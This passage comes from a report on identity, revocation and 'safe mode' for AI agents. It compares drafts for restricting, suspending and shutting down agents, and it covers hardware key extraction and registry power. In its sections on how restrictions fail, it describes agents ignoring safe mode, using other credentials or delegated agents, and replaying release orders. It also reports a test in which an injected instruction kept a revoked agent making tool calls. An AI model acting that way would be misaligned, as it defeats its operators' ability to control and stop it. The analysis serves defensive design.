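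An eSIM, the programmable SIM built into phones and other connected devices, also contains a certified key. In July 2025 the Polish company Security Explorations reported that it had extracted such a key from an eSIM chip made by Kigen. The key let the company download mobile operators' subscriber profiles in readable form. The attack began with physical access to the chip and relied on publicly known test keys. An attacker could have copied an agent identity based on such a chip. Kigen has issued a fix.

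Some processors can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what software a machine is running. A shop could use one to confirm that the payment agent is running the claimed version. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on server processors from Intel and AMD. They extracted secret keys from the processors' protected areas, sometimes including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. An earlier attack, WireTap, had extracted an attestation key from an older generation of Intel servers.

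TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and administrator control of its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

Anyone with an extracted attestation key can sign a false report on any computer. They could claim, for example, that version 1.0.0 of the payment agent is running on a genuine protected machine when neither the version nor the machine is real. A shop that accepts reports from every genuine Intel server cannot detect the forgery until Intel revokes the extracted key.

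How much this matters depends on whom the hardware is supposed to keep out. It matters little to a company protecting its agent's key from criminals on the internet, because they have no physical access to the server. But a shop that uses attestation to check up on the company is relying on a machine held by the company itself or by a hosting firm the company pays, and either can meet the preconditions. From an attestation, the shop can conclude mainly that cheating would take them some effort and expense.

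Drake's limit on identities is more robust, because a thief who extracts the certified key from one device still gets only one identity in the registry. The limit fails if somebody steals a manufacturer's certification key, since the thief could then certify any number of devices that don't exist. The manufacturers' keys are therefore also trust anchors for hardware-based identity, and neither the registry nor the shop controls how well they are protected.

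### Root keys and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could derive a private root key from the public one, which every shop has. The theft would leave no trace at the registry, and no hardware module could prevent it. APNIC points out that most DNSSEC keys are used for no more than a year or two, so their owners can wait to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. The owner of a root key that lasts eight years has less time to wait, and a root installed by hand in hundreds of shops may stay in use even longer.

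The DNS root's next planned signature algorithm, the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, produces shorter signatures than the present one, RSA, but a quantum computer would break both. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records 12 responses to the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will carry out the plan unchanged, generating an ECDSA key in 2027 and phasing out the RSA key in 2029.

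The size of post-quantum signatures is a particular obstacle for DNS, where APNIC advises keeping responses under about 1,210 bytes. The main post-quantum signature scheme that the US government standardised in 2024 is ML-DSA. Its smallest signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an ECDSA signature. A few extra kilobytes hardly matter for the certificates that agents exchange, because these travel over ordinary encrypted connections.

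Among the agent designs, Drake's October draft includes a section on changing algorithms and post-quantum cryptography. Few shops have installed a new registry's root yet, so the registry could more easily issue two roots from the start, one conventional and one post-quantum, and have shops require a valid chain from both. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. If shops accepted either chain, breaking the weaker scheme would be enough, and the second root would add no protection.

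For the post-quantum root, the registry could choose a scheme such as SLH-DSA, which relies only on the strength of a hash function. Its shortest standard signatures are 7,856 bytes and slow to produce. This would burden a key that signs 28 certificates a second, but not an offline root that signs a few times a year.

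## Safe mode and its circumvention

Safe mode is a state of reduced permissions for an agent whose identity, authority or behaviour is in doubt. A company can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but it may only suspect a theft for hours. Suppose a company's payment agent misses two scheduled reports to its registry and, in the same hour, orders from a supplier it has never used. Someone may have hijacked the agent, or it may have found a good price during a network fault. In safe mode, the agent might still read delivery notices and report to the company, but it could not place orders, sign documents or start other agents.

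A shutdown ends the agent's process. This can do damage, because an agent that stops halfway through a purchase may leave the account charged but no order placed. Suspending an agent's identifier changes its record in a registry, so shops that check the record stop trusting the identifier, but the agent's software keeps running with all its tools and passwords.

Safe mode also differs from a model's trained refusals. Training makes a model likely to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon, regardless of the agent's current status. Safe mode has to block ordinary actions that models aren't trained to refuse, such as ordering forty chairs.

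### What the drafts specify

"Safe mode" has no settled meaning in agent standards, and drafts that describe something similar use their own names. Aylward's AIGA calls it restricted mode and describes it in two ways. Under its rules for agents that lose contact, a restricted agent may carry out pre-approved safe operations and communicate with the authority that governs it. In its list of shutdown modes, a restricted agent may only communicate with that authority. The payment agent could therefore read delivery notices only under the first description.

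*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes three kinds of signed stop order. "Suspend" pauses the agent's outgoing calls and queues incoming requests. "Terminate" ends the session and voids unsettled payments, but the operator may then restart the agent. "Halt" stops everything at once and blocks new copies until the same authority or a higher one signs a release. A company can stop one agent or its whole fleet, but not agents outside its own branch of the hierarchy.

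*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) requires the software around an agent to suspend it if it drifts from its contract, for example by calling tools that are not on its list. If two warning signs appear within 60 seconds, the suspension must be immediate. The agent must not resume by itself, even after a timeout, and the record of its release must identify a person. However, the draft's eight lifecycle states, from "initializing" to "retired", do not include a suspended state, so two programs that follow the draft could report a suspended agent differently.

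Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* sorts agents into privilege rings by a trust score. Agents that score 0.60 or less go into the sandbox, the least privileged ring, as do agents with no assigned ring. This default is useful because a missing record then leads to fewer permissions.

In Gebauer (2026), in *Internet Agent Communication Protocol*, other agents impose the restriction by downgrading their sessions with an agent whose reputation has fallen. The reputation *R* starts at 1.0, and after each period *t* it becomes

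*R(t) = 0.12 M(t) + 0.88 R(t − 1)*, with *M = 0.45 S + 0.35 A − 0.20 P*.

*S* is the share of the agent's important control messages with valid signatures, *A* is its verified availability for contracted processing, and *P* is a penalty for misconduct. Each is between 0 and 1. If *R* is below 0.7, other agents must block the agent, limit its bandwidth, or demand a harder computational puzzle before they connect.

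The payment agent does no processing for others. If that counts as *A = 0*, an otherwise perfect record gives *M = 0.45*, and the agent's reputation drops below 0.7 after seven periods even without misconduct. The reputation settles at 0.45, where Gebauer's formula adds 10 bits to the puzzle, making it about 1,000 times as hard. A downgrade could serve as a warning about an agent only if Gebauer changed the weights or exempted agents like this one.

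Each of these proposals is either an individual Internet-Draft or a company's own specification. The listed expiry dates are 5 October 2026 for Larsson's draft, 10 December 2026 for Howlett's and 29 January 2027 for Gebauer's.

### Liveness tokens and the last check-in

AIGA's main instrument is the liveness token, a short-lived statement in which the authority confirms that it has recently checked the agent. At each check-in, the agent sends a report on its status and the integrity of its software. The authority verifies the report and returns a token, its expiry time and the time of the next check-in. The token refers to the agent's certified key and to one installation.

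Aylward requires repeated checks because an agent can start with approved software and be hijacked an hour later. Once the agent's token expires, nobody should trust it to operate at its certified risk tier. The tier determines how often the agent must check in and how long it may run without contact.

| AIGA tier | Examples in the draft | Check-in | Permitted time without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
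| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Every 24 hours | No limit |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Every hour | No limit |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour, using stored approvals |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure | Continuous | 5 minutes, then restricted mode |
| T4 | Weaponised systems | Real time | None |

How long an agent keeps its full permissions after its last check-in depends on who is checking. If *E* is the token's lifetime and *ε* is the largest error in the shop's clock, the shop accepts the agent for at most

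*F_shop = E + ε*.

Aylward gives no figure for *E*, but it must be at least as long as the check-in interval *I*, or even an honest agent would be without a token between check-ins. A T1 agent's token must therefore last at least an hour, and a T0 agent's at least a day.

On the agent's own machine, the limit is the permitted time without contact, *O*. The draft does not specify whether this time starts at the last successful check-in or at the first missed one, so

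*F_machine = O* or *F_machine = I + O*.

The payment agent would probably belong in T2. Suppose its tokens last 10 minutes, so that it can miss one check-in, and it loses contact just after checking in at 14:00. A shop with an accurate clock refuses it from 14:10, but the kernel, AIGA's control software on the agent's machine, lets it continue until 15:00 or 15:05. Between those times, the agent can still use any service that doesn't ask for a token. A T0 or T1 agent may continue without any time limit, so an expired token restricts it only where a relying party checks the token.

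An agent that is still in contact can receive new restrictions at its next check-in, which happens within 5 minutes in T2 but can take up to 24 hours in T0. The authority can also send a signed shutdown command, and shops must check whether the authority has revoked the agent's certificate. These two routes may be faster, but the draft doesn't set a time limit for either.

An earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), requires agents in the two highest risk classes to send a hardware attestation every 60 seconds. But an agent can also obtain a session token that is valid for almost an hour, and other agents accept the token after a quick check that doesn't involve the authority. If the attestations stop, other agents may not notice for nearly an hour.

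Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, shortens this period to less than a minute for agents that depend on heartbeats from a parent agent. Each signed heartbeat contains the number of the current time interval, and a child agent must include a recent one in every proof of its identity. The service it contacts needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check this, so the check still works if the network connection to the registry is down. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the children lose access after at most

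*W = W_max + Δ + ε*,

where *W_max* is the maximum age of a heartbeat and *Δ* is the interval between heartbeats. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 and a clock error of 1, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, measured a delay of 39.2 seconds before access ended when clocks were accurate, compared with the 40 seconds the formula gives. A service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted old heartbeats for 70 seconds. In a test with shorter time settings, he stopped the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. A thief who extracts the parent's heartbeat key can defeat the scheme by continuing the heartbeats after the parent has stopped.

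### Where to enforce the restriction

A company could implement safe mode by adding a sentence to the payment agent's instructions, such as "Place no orders until further notice." Only the agent's own compliance would then stop it from placing an order. But the company turned safe mode on because it suspects that the agent, or whoever is giving it instructions, can't be trusted, so the restriction is weakest in the cases that worry the company most.

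The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* says that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, whereas an agent without a way to escalate the problem carries on. People may not always stop, but an employee would usually know that their authority had ended, while an agent may not have received the message.

Deochake tested the difference with a worker agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini and received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. With only guardrails inside its own software as a defence, the agent made 20 successful tool calls after its parent was revoked. When the tools themselves required a fresh heartbeat, all 10 of its attempts failed. A newer model might have made fewer than 20 calls in the first test, but the heartbeat requirement would block any model's calls because the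 tools enforce it.

Self-enforcement is still useful for ordinary faults. If a certificate expires or a server goes down, an honest agent that stops placing orders saves everyone trouble, and the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

The second place to enforce safe mode is the machine that runs the agent. AIGA's kernel intercepts attempts to run code, use the network, change files, start processes, use cryptographic keys or claim computing resources. It can block an order before it leaves the machine, even if the shop doesn't know about the restriction. This protects the company from its agent, but gives the shop less protection from the company, which controls the machine and might want the orders to continue. For T3 and T4 agents, Aylward requires attestations from two different kinds of protected hardware, so that compromising one chip is not enough to forge them.

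The third place to enforce safe mode is the relying party. A shop that refuses orders from a restricted agent doesn't have to trust the agent, its machine or its operator. In Howlett's design, an agent presents a signed badge whenever it connects to a service, and the service checks the badge against a public registry. If the authority has revoked the badge, the service ends the connection, and the agent's spending token is frozen at the same time.

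Outside enforcement covers only the channels it controls, as Howlett acknowledges. An agent with a revoked badge keeps running on whatever local resources it has, and his draft doesn't try to stop it there. The payment agent could still read the company's supplier list and use services that don't check badges. An instruction to stop would cover these cases too, but only if the agent obeyed it.

The objection is correct about coverage, but it gives no reason to trust self-enforcement, since an agent that ignores the instruction ignores it everywhere. The objection does show that a company should know which channels its agent has before it needs safe mode. Blocking a gateway covers every outside service if all the agent's traffic has to pass through it, but if the agent also has an unmonitored connection, the company can't tell what safe mode prevents.

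The objection also weakens Howlett's claim that the system works as long as most of the market checks badges. Being shut out of most services gives an operator who wants to do business a strong incentive to comply, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that needs only one service. If nineteen of an agent's twenty services refuse it but the company's bank still accepts it, the company can still lose its money.

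### How a restriction fails

The simplest failure is that the agent ignores safe mode. It may be following hidden instructions, its software may contain an error, or it may treat the restriction as an obstacle to its task. The defence is to enforce the restriction outside the agent, on its machine and at the services it uses. The record that the agent is restricted must also be kept outside the agent, because an agent that can edit this record could lift its own restriction.

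An agent can also comply with the restriction on its own identity but still act through another identity or credential. If the company restricts the agent's identity, payments.example.com, but the agent knows an employee's password, it can log in to the shop as an ordinary customer. Or the agent may have delegated work to a second agent that nobody has restricted. The orders then appear under the wrong name, which also weakens accountability.

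The defence is to let the agent use credentials it cannot read. In Howlett's design, a separate program called the Vault holds passwords and service keys in secure hardware and makes calls for the agent. The agent sees only short-lived session keys and a spending token with a limit. When the company restricts the agent, the Vault stops making calls, and the agent has no password to use elsewhere. This works only for credentials the agent never had, so a company that introduces a vault should replace every password the agent has seen. When the agent has delegated work, heartbeats like Deochake's pass the restriction on to the agents working under it.

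New identities are harder to prevent. In Gebauer's protocol, an identifier is a public key, and every new identifier starts with a reputation of 1.0. An agent with a reputation of 0.4 would therefore be better off under a new key. Gebauer allows a change of identifier only on an administrator's instruction, after a compromise or at the end of a task, but other agents can't tell that a new key belongs to an agent they have dealt with before. Drake's rule of one identity per chip would make changing identifiers expensive. Starting new identifiers at a low reputation would also help, but it would treat honest newcomers as suspects.

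Someone can also end a restriction by replaying an old release order. Suppose the company puts the payment agent into safe mode on Monday, releases it on Tuesday, and restricts it again on Friday. Tuesday's release order still has a valid signature. If the kernel checks only the signature, anyone who kept a copy of the order can cancel Friday's restriction.

To prevent this, each order needs the identifier of the agent it applies to, plus a number and an expiry time like those in a status record. The kernel must accept an order only if its number is higher than the last one it accepted, whereas a shop may read the same version of a status record many times. If Tuesday's release was order 17 and Friday's restriction was order 18, the kernel refuses order 17 when it arrives again. The kernel should keep the last number where neither the agent nor a restored backup can lower it, such as in a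 security chip whose counter only goes up.

The drafts do not fully specify numbering and expiry for the signed messages that change an agent's state. In his earlier draft, Aylward has agents number their own messages, but he mentions no number or expiry time for these signed messages. His later draft requires a signed restart token after a shutdown but does not state how long the token lasts. Howlett's example stop order contains a time but no number, and its expiry field is empty.

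Cloudflare's reference architecture, *The Agent Access Model*, has no release orders within a task, so an attacker has no old order to reuse. When a specified event occurs, the system removes permissions from the agent and from everything else working on the same task. The permissions return only in a new task that somebody has authorised. The disadvantage is that a false alarm prevents the agent from finishing a long task, even if the company clears the alarm five minutes later.

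Finally, a restricted agent may reach a service that never supported status checks, or one that checks only at the start of a session that lasts all day. The defence is for every service to check the agent's status before each action that matters. Howlett requires a check on every incoming connection but lets services store the answer for a time set by the registry's operator, so a "real time" check may be as out of date as that setting allows. Aylward proposes that the authority publish a signed list of quarantined agents every 15 minutes, and expects cloud providers and internet companies to block them. That would cover many services that don't check for themselves, but it depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

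### Valid credentials outside the task

An agent can also go beyond its task before anyone thinks to restrict it. Suppose the payment agent is comparing prices and finds a working password for a supplier's ordering system. If the agent logs in, the supplier's server accepts the password, but a valid credential doesn't show whether the agent using it is still acting within its assigned task.

An identity check establishes who is making a request, but a separate check is needed to establish whether the request is within the agent's scope, meaning the actions and targets its operator has authorised. Larsson requires comparing every tool call with the list in the agent's contract before the call goes ahead. Howlett's spending tokens are tied to one agent or session and work only for the kinds of service the owner has allowed.

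These limits apply even while nobody suspects the agent. Safe mode starts only after a person or an alarm detects a problem, and Deochake acknowledges that his 41 seconds do not include this detection time.

### Forcing an agent into safe mode

Safe mode also gives outsiders a new way to disable agents. If an agent loses its permissions when it misses a check-in, anyone who can block check-ins can take those permissions away without stealing a key. A competitor might disable the payment agent during an auction, or a saboteur might stop every agent that runs a power grid.

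In AIGA, an attacker can force T3 agents, the tier for critical infrastructure, into restricted mode by cutting their connection to the authority for more than five minutes. If the agents switch to a backup authority in another region, they still operate in restricted mode. T4 agents may not run offline at all. With Deochake's recommended settings, 40 seconds without heartbeats is enough to lock out an honest group of agents. He acknowledges that a service can't distinguish blocked heartbeats from a revocation.

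Deochake puts the chance of losing four heartbeats in a row at 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if the network loses 10% of them at random. In his simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, probably because some agents lost their first heartbeat and had no older one to show. Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes reduced the rate to 0.01%. But an attacker who controls the agent's only internet connection can block every heartbeat on both routes, so extra routes help against this attack only if they reach the agent through separate connections.

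An outsider may also be able to trigger a restriction without interfering with the network. Larsson's warning signs include an unusually large request and a detected attempt to plant hidden instructions. A stranger could include both in one message, and the draft would then require the agent to be suspended immediately, even if it had correctly rejected the message. It would be safer to refuse the sender and suspend the agent only for signs in its own behaviour, such as calls to forbidden tools.

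In Gebauer's protocol, the attacker could lower the payment agent's reputation with false reports. Five reports in a period bring the misconduct penalty to its maximum. If the attacker could get that many accepted every period, the agent's reputation would settle at 0.25 instead of 0.45. Gebauer limits the difficulty of the puzzle so that false reports can't shut an agent out completely. But he also recommends that other agents reject new sessions from any agent below 0.3, and the limit on the puzzle doesn't affect that rule.

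An attacker can also replay stop orders. If the payment agent accepts Monday's stop order again on Wednesday, the attacker can switch safe mode on at will. Stop orders therefore need numbers as much as release orders do. If a stop order has an expiry time, it should limit how long someone can deliver the order, not how long the restriction lasts. Otherwise, a suspected agent would get its permissions back just by waiting.

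### Grace periods or immediate restriction

A grace period lets an agent continue for a while after a missed check-in. It makes forced safe mode harder, since the attacker must block the connection for longer, but it gives a hijacked agent the same extra time. In Deochake's scheme, a grace period of *g* intervals extends the limit to

*W = W_max + Δ + ε + gΔ*.

With *g* = 3 and the earlier settings, the limit rises from 41 to 71 seconds. AIGA's one-hour allowance for T2 agents is far longer. During that hour, the kernel relies on stored approvals, and one of Aylward's example rules approves every payment of up to $1,000. If a thief cuts the connection and has the payment agent place two $1,000 orders a minute, the kernel lets through 120 orders worth $120,000. A cap on total spending while the connection is down would prevent this, but Aylward's example rules don't include one.

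The choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose *q* is the probability that a missed check-in means the agent is compromised, *c* is the loss per minute if a compromised agent continues, and *r* is the loss per minute if an honest agent stops. Immediate restriction costs less on average if

*q × c > (1 − q) × r*.

Suppose that one missed check-in in 1,000 comes from an attack, that a compromised agent could spend $2,000 a minute, and that stopping an honest one costs $5 a minute. The expected loss is then $2 a minute with a grace period and about $5 with immediate restriction, so a grace period is better. If the agent can transfer $100,000 a minute, the expected loss with a grace period rises to $100 a minute, and immediate restriction is clearly better. But the one-in-1,000 rate is not fixed. Once thieves know that an agent keeps its permissions after losing contact, they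 have a reason to cut the connection, and that rate will rise.

One agent may also perform both kinds of action, so a single rule for the whole agent is unnecessarily crude. For agents with unreliable connections, Larsson proposes a finer rule. While the agent can't reach its certificate authority, it must immediately stop every action above minimal risk, but it may continue the rest for 5 minutes or 10% of the certificate's remaining validity, whichever is shorter. An agent whose certificate expires in 20 minutes would get 2 minutes. The payment agent could keep reading delivery notices during that time but would have to stop ordering chairs at once.

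OpenIntent, a specification for agents that receive their tasks through a server, also responds in two steps. After a first period without heartbeats, the server marks the agent as unhealthy and issues a warning, but the agent keeps its tasks. After a longer silence, the server marks it as dead and ends its claims on those tasks. The warning gives the operator time to check whether the network or the agent has failed. It doesn't reduce the agent's permissions, so it suits reversible work.

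The operator must also decide how a restriction ends. An agent that only lost contact could get its permissions back automatically after a successful check-in, while one that behaved suspiciously should wait for a person to review it. If a person must approve every release, an attacker who blocks check-ins for a few minutes could leave the staff with thousands of agents to examine. The staff would then be under pressure to release them all at once, including any hijacked ones. Recording why each agent entered safe mode would let the staff release those that only lost contact and examine the others individually.

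## Who holds the root, and how that power can be misused

An outsider who wants to disable the payment agent has to block its check-ins or get other parties to believe false reports about it. The organisation that runs the agent's registry can disable the agent with one command. Even an honest organisation may make a mistake, favour its own customers or obey a court, and its signatures are valid in every case.

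### Harm without a stolen key

The lawful holder of a trust anchor can wrongly revoke an agent, for instance after believing a competitor's false complaint. A government can also force a revocation. In 2012, US authorities obtained a warrant against bodog.com, a gambling site whose owners had registered the domain through a Canadian company. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, then redirected the domain for visitors worldwide.

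A holder can also refuse to register someone. In 2022, several Western certificate authorities stopped serving Russian organisations under sanctions. The Russian government set up its own root, which Chrome and Firefox do not accept.

Favoured treatment is harder to spot. ANS v2 leaves the scoring of agents to outside services, but Courtney and colleagues say an agent's identity score should rise if its owner buys a certificate for which the authority has checked the organisation as well as the domain. GoDaddy, where Courtney works, sells such certificates. The extra check is useful, but the rule also lets companies pay for a better score. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a smaller advantage for GoDaddy domains, which are checked automatically, while owners of other domains have to complete a separate challenge.

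### Building on domain names

Like Ihsanullah, Williams (2026) wants to build on the institutions that domains already have. His paper, *DNS-Centric Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, cites about 40 years of operating experience and a root whose control is shared across borders. A company that owns its domain can change suppliers by editing one DNS record. He warns that commercial agent registries might have opaque rules or sell prominent placement to less reputable agents. In *ANS*, Bladel (2026) gave a similar warning to companies that sell domains under ICANN's rules, describing a future in which two or three firms control agent identity and charge fees like those of app stores.

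*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a single DNS answer containing an agent's address, capabilities, protocol and certificate fingerprint, along with a DNSSEC signature. Few public agents list all this, so the estimate uses 119,757 addresses of ordinary web services and the tool lists of servers that agents can call. The answer came to 1,026 bytes, below the 1,232-byte limit that engineers recommend for a single packet. This shows that DNS can carry the data, but it doesn't settle whether DNS operators should have power over agents.

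These proponents have a commercial interest. GoDaddy sells domains and certificates. Verisign, where Seethiraju and colleagues work, collects a fee for every .com name. Williams's employer, Infoblox, sells DNS management and security. Bladel told his audience to expect more than a billion agents by 2030, compared with about 350 million registered domains, and asked them to build ANS into their own services.

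A domain's registrar (the company that sold it) and the registry above it can each make the name stop working everywhere, and courts in their home countries can order them to do so. A company has some choice over which countries these are. If it registers under .nl, for example, the registry is in the Netherlands. ICANN has been reluctant to act against whole countries, and in 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to withdraw .ru. Williams considers the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) an advantage because it is an accepted takedown process. But the policy covers only names registered in bad faith that resemble a trademark, so it offers no appeal to a company whose agent lost its name for another reason.

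ANS v2 adds more points of control. An agent's two certificates have separate revocation paths, and Courtney and colleagues call the Registration Authority and the log "chokepoints". They plan for several competing authorities, so that a company refused by one could go to another. A monitoring service can publish evidence against an agent but can't revoke it, which separates accusation from enforcement.

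Lost keys are easiest to replace in domain-based designs that issue certificates. A company proves again that it controls the domain and gets a new certificate. If it has also lost the password to its domain account, the registrar's staff can restore access after checking the company's documents.

### A new authority for agents

Drake divides his registry among several organisations to limit the power of each, and none of them may revoke, erase or reassign an identity. If a Registrar treats an agent badly, the agent can move to another by signing a transfer request, normally without the first Registrar's consent. The Registry Operator must serve all Registrars equally and deposit encrypted copies of its data so that a successor could take over.

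The operator could still disable an agent in practice. Before a shop accepts a token, it must ask the registry which Registrar currently serves the agent. If the operator falsely answers that there is none, the shop refuses the token. This would break the rules, but the shop would have no other authoritative source to consult. Drake acknowledges that his protocol can't protect organisations from court orders, sanctions or physical seizure.

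Some mistakes also can't be undone because the records are permanent. If a Registrar reserves a security chip for the wrong key, the chip's real owner can never enrol it. The remedy is to discipline the Registrar rather than release the chip, because releasing it would weaken the limit on identities.

So far, the roles are separated mainly on paper. Drake operates a Registrar, 1id.com, and his draft also lists a reference registry and a draft governance portal on a related domain. The permanent identifiers are free, and the commercial product is the readable nickname, which Registrars manage. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) describes another new system, in which "Root acceptance" is one of the steps that make an identity admissible. Whoever controls that step can refuse an agent before anyone else can deal with it.

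In Drake's system, an agent that loses its key can regain control of its identity only if its owner enrolled a backup device beforehand. Drake chose this rule because otherwise a thief could claim to have lost the device and enrol a new one.

### Doing without a common root

Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits agents badly. It assumes that everybody trusts the registrar and that each agent has one lasting address, whereas people copy and retire agents within seconds on platforms that don't trust one another. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, compute the identifier from the public key *P*, as

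*identifier = base32(RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(P)))*,

with a short prefix for the type of key. The two hash functions reduce the key to 160 bits, and base32 writes these as text. Nobody assigns the identifier, so nobody can refuse to issue it. Neither team works for a seller of registrations, although two of Duda's co-authors work for Huawei, which makes network equipment.

Other agents still need somewhere to look up the key and find out who is responsible for it. Duda and colleagues consider blockchains a poor fit because agents change quickly and blockchain records can't be changed. This overstates the problem, since an owner can add a newer entry that replaces the old one, as KERI does. Duda and colleagues prefer to store the records in DNS or in IPFS, a distributed file system, and they base trust on domain names, agent providers, and brokers that keep directories of agents. A court could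 therefore order a broker to delist the agent. Its identifier would still work, but potential customers might not find it.

Ledgers are harder to control, though their operators also respond to pressure. After the US government sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in 2022, operators that left out its transactions produced more than 70% of new Ethereum blocks on some days. Other operators still included them, so the transactions were delayed but not stopped.

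Williams counted 18 proposals on agent identity at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and classed 16 of them as independent of DNS. Some of those 16 still have a root, because they use central registries. AGNTCY, a project led by Cisco with more than 65 supporting organisations, is a clearer example of a rootless design, since its directory uses neither DNS nor a central registry.

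| | Domain names | New registry | No common root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can disable the agent everywhere | The domain's registrar or registry; in ANS v2, also whoever revokes its Identity Certificate | Nobody under the rules; the Registry Operator in practice | Nobody except the holder of the key |
| Who can be coerced | Registrars, registries and certificate authorities | Registrars, the Registry Operator and the governance authority | The agent's owner, its provider, brokers and ledger operators |
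| What happens if the key is lost | The company proves control of the domain and gets a new certificate | A backup device restores control; without one, it is gone for good | Control is gone for good, unless the owner kept a successor key, as in KERI |

Anyone who can give a company its identifier back after it loses the key can also be ordered to give the identifier to someone else, so no design can offer both easy recovery and complete protection from coercion. Shared control of the root can restrain a dishonest employee, but it restrains a court only if enough custodians live outside its jurisdiction.

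### What status checks reveal

A registry's operator can also misuse what it learns from live status checks, which show whom an agent deals with and how often. If an agent books medical appointments for one person, the checks could reveal which clinics that person visits.

Drake calls his permanent identifier "intentionally a strong correlator" and accepts that it can expose the people behind an agent. His rules keep contact details out of public answers and limit the records an operator may keep. But shops still have to look up the identifier, so the operator can see the pattern of lookups, and the rules allow it to keep records the law requires. A government could therefore order an honest operator to collect the data that the privacy rules were meant to stop it from collecting.

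Williams puts the total at about 500 trillion domain name system (DNS) queries a day, with more than 90% answered from cached copies, so the operators of the root and of .com see only a small share. The company that runs a shop's resolver sees much more. In DNSid, the company accountable for an agent chooses the service that handles status checks. If that company runs the service itself, it mostly learns where its agent does business, which it already knew.

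In ANS v2, a client that queries the log reveals to the log's operator which agent it is dealing with. The agent's owner can avoid this by attaching a receipt from the log to the agent's public description, so that the client can verify the registration offline. The receipt proves that the registration was once in the log, but not that it is still valid. Anyone can read the log without logging in, so competitors can see when a company registers a new agent or version.

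A downloaded status list hides which credential the shop is checking, but this gives little protection if the list covers only one company's agents. A relying party with its own copy of a ledger can check credentials without revealing which ones, but everything written to a public ledger stays visible. For routine purchases, a list renewed every 15 minutes seems a good compromise. A large bank transfer may justify a live check, even though it reveals which credential is being checked.

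The owner's legal identity doesn't have to be public. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for example for a lawsuit. Otherwise, the agent could show only that a real person is responsible for it. The intermediary would be one more organisation that a court could compel to reveal the owner, although an injured customer may need the court to have that power.

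### A court order and the hospitals that depend on the agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that logs in to hospital record systems in a dozen countries and checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A competitor persuades a court in the company's home country that the agent uses a patented method, and the court orders the agent's identifier revoked.

If the agent uses a .com domain, a US court can order Verisign to disable it. Hospital resolvers may keep the old record for up to two days, after which lookups fail everywhere. A court in another country would need a registrar or registry within its jurisdiction, or the cooperation of a US court.

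In ANS v2, a domain seizure can have effects beyond those the court intended. The Registration Authority must revoke an agent whose domain has changed hands. This rule is meant for sales, but a seizure may look like a sale, in which case an authority in a country whose courts had issued no order would also revoke the agent.

Courts sometimes consider outsiders who depend on a name. In 2016, a US appeals court refused to let people with unpaid judgments against Iran take control of .ir, partly because of the harm to third parties. The hospitals could make a similar argument if they heard about the order in time, but a system that distributes revocations within 60 seconds gives them no chance to object.

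In Drake's system, the court could order the agent's Registrar to stop issuing tokens. The suggested token lifetime is five minutes, so the hospitals would soon start refusing the agent. The agent could then move to a Registrar abroad and resume work, unless its owner had switched on a "sponsor hold". This optional protection against hijacking requires the current Registrar to approve any transfer, and a Registrar under court order might refuse.

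Drake points out that an order to remove a Registrar's accreditation can't single out one agent. This could make matters worse for the hospitals, because every agent the Registrar serves would stop until it had moved to another Registrar. An order against the Registry Operator would be more serious, since the agent could not escape it by changing Registrars. A successor could restore the service from the deposited data, but nobody has yet set up the authority that would appoint one.

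The hospitals can continue to accept the agent if it has a self-certifying identifier and there is no common root. The court can still fine the company or order it to switch the agent off. If the company switches it off, the hospitals lose the agent whichever identity design is used.

If the court had instead found that the agent recommends fatal doses, the hospitals would want it revoked worldwide as fast as possible. Under a rootless design, each hospital would have to learn of the danger separately. The technology can't distinguish a justified order from an unjustified one, and conflicting orders are quite likely. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that an agent that follows the EU's transparency rules may violate China's labelling rules.

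One way to reduce the conflict is to publish a signed notice that names the court and its reason, and let each relying party decide how to respond. Drake already allows findings about a dishonest Registrar to appear as notes on the affected records without erasing any identity. A hospital could refuse the agent immediately after a safety finding, but in a patent dispute keep using it for a month while finding a replacement. This seems the best arrangement for critical services, but it requires rules made in advance and staff to read the notices. Shops should still automatically refuse a payment agent whose key has been stolen.

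### Whether identity makes agents safer

The main reason to accept such a powerful institution is that identifying agents might prevent harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that it may be unclear whom to investigate after an accident, or whom to contact to shut a system down. The paper compares agent identifiers to the tail numbers that link each aircraft to its maintenance and incident history. Each identifier would cover one running instance, such as a single user's session, because two copies of the same model can behave differently. If an agent starts other agents, their identifiers could refer back to it, which would help investigators trace an influence campaign to its source.

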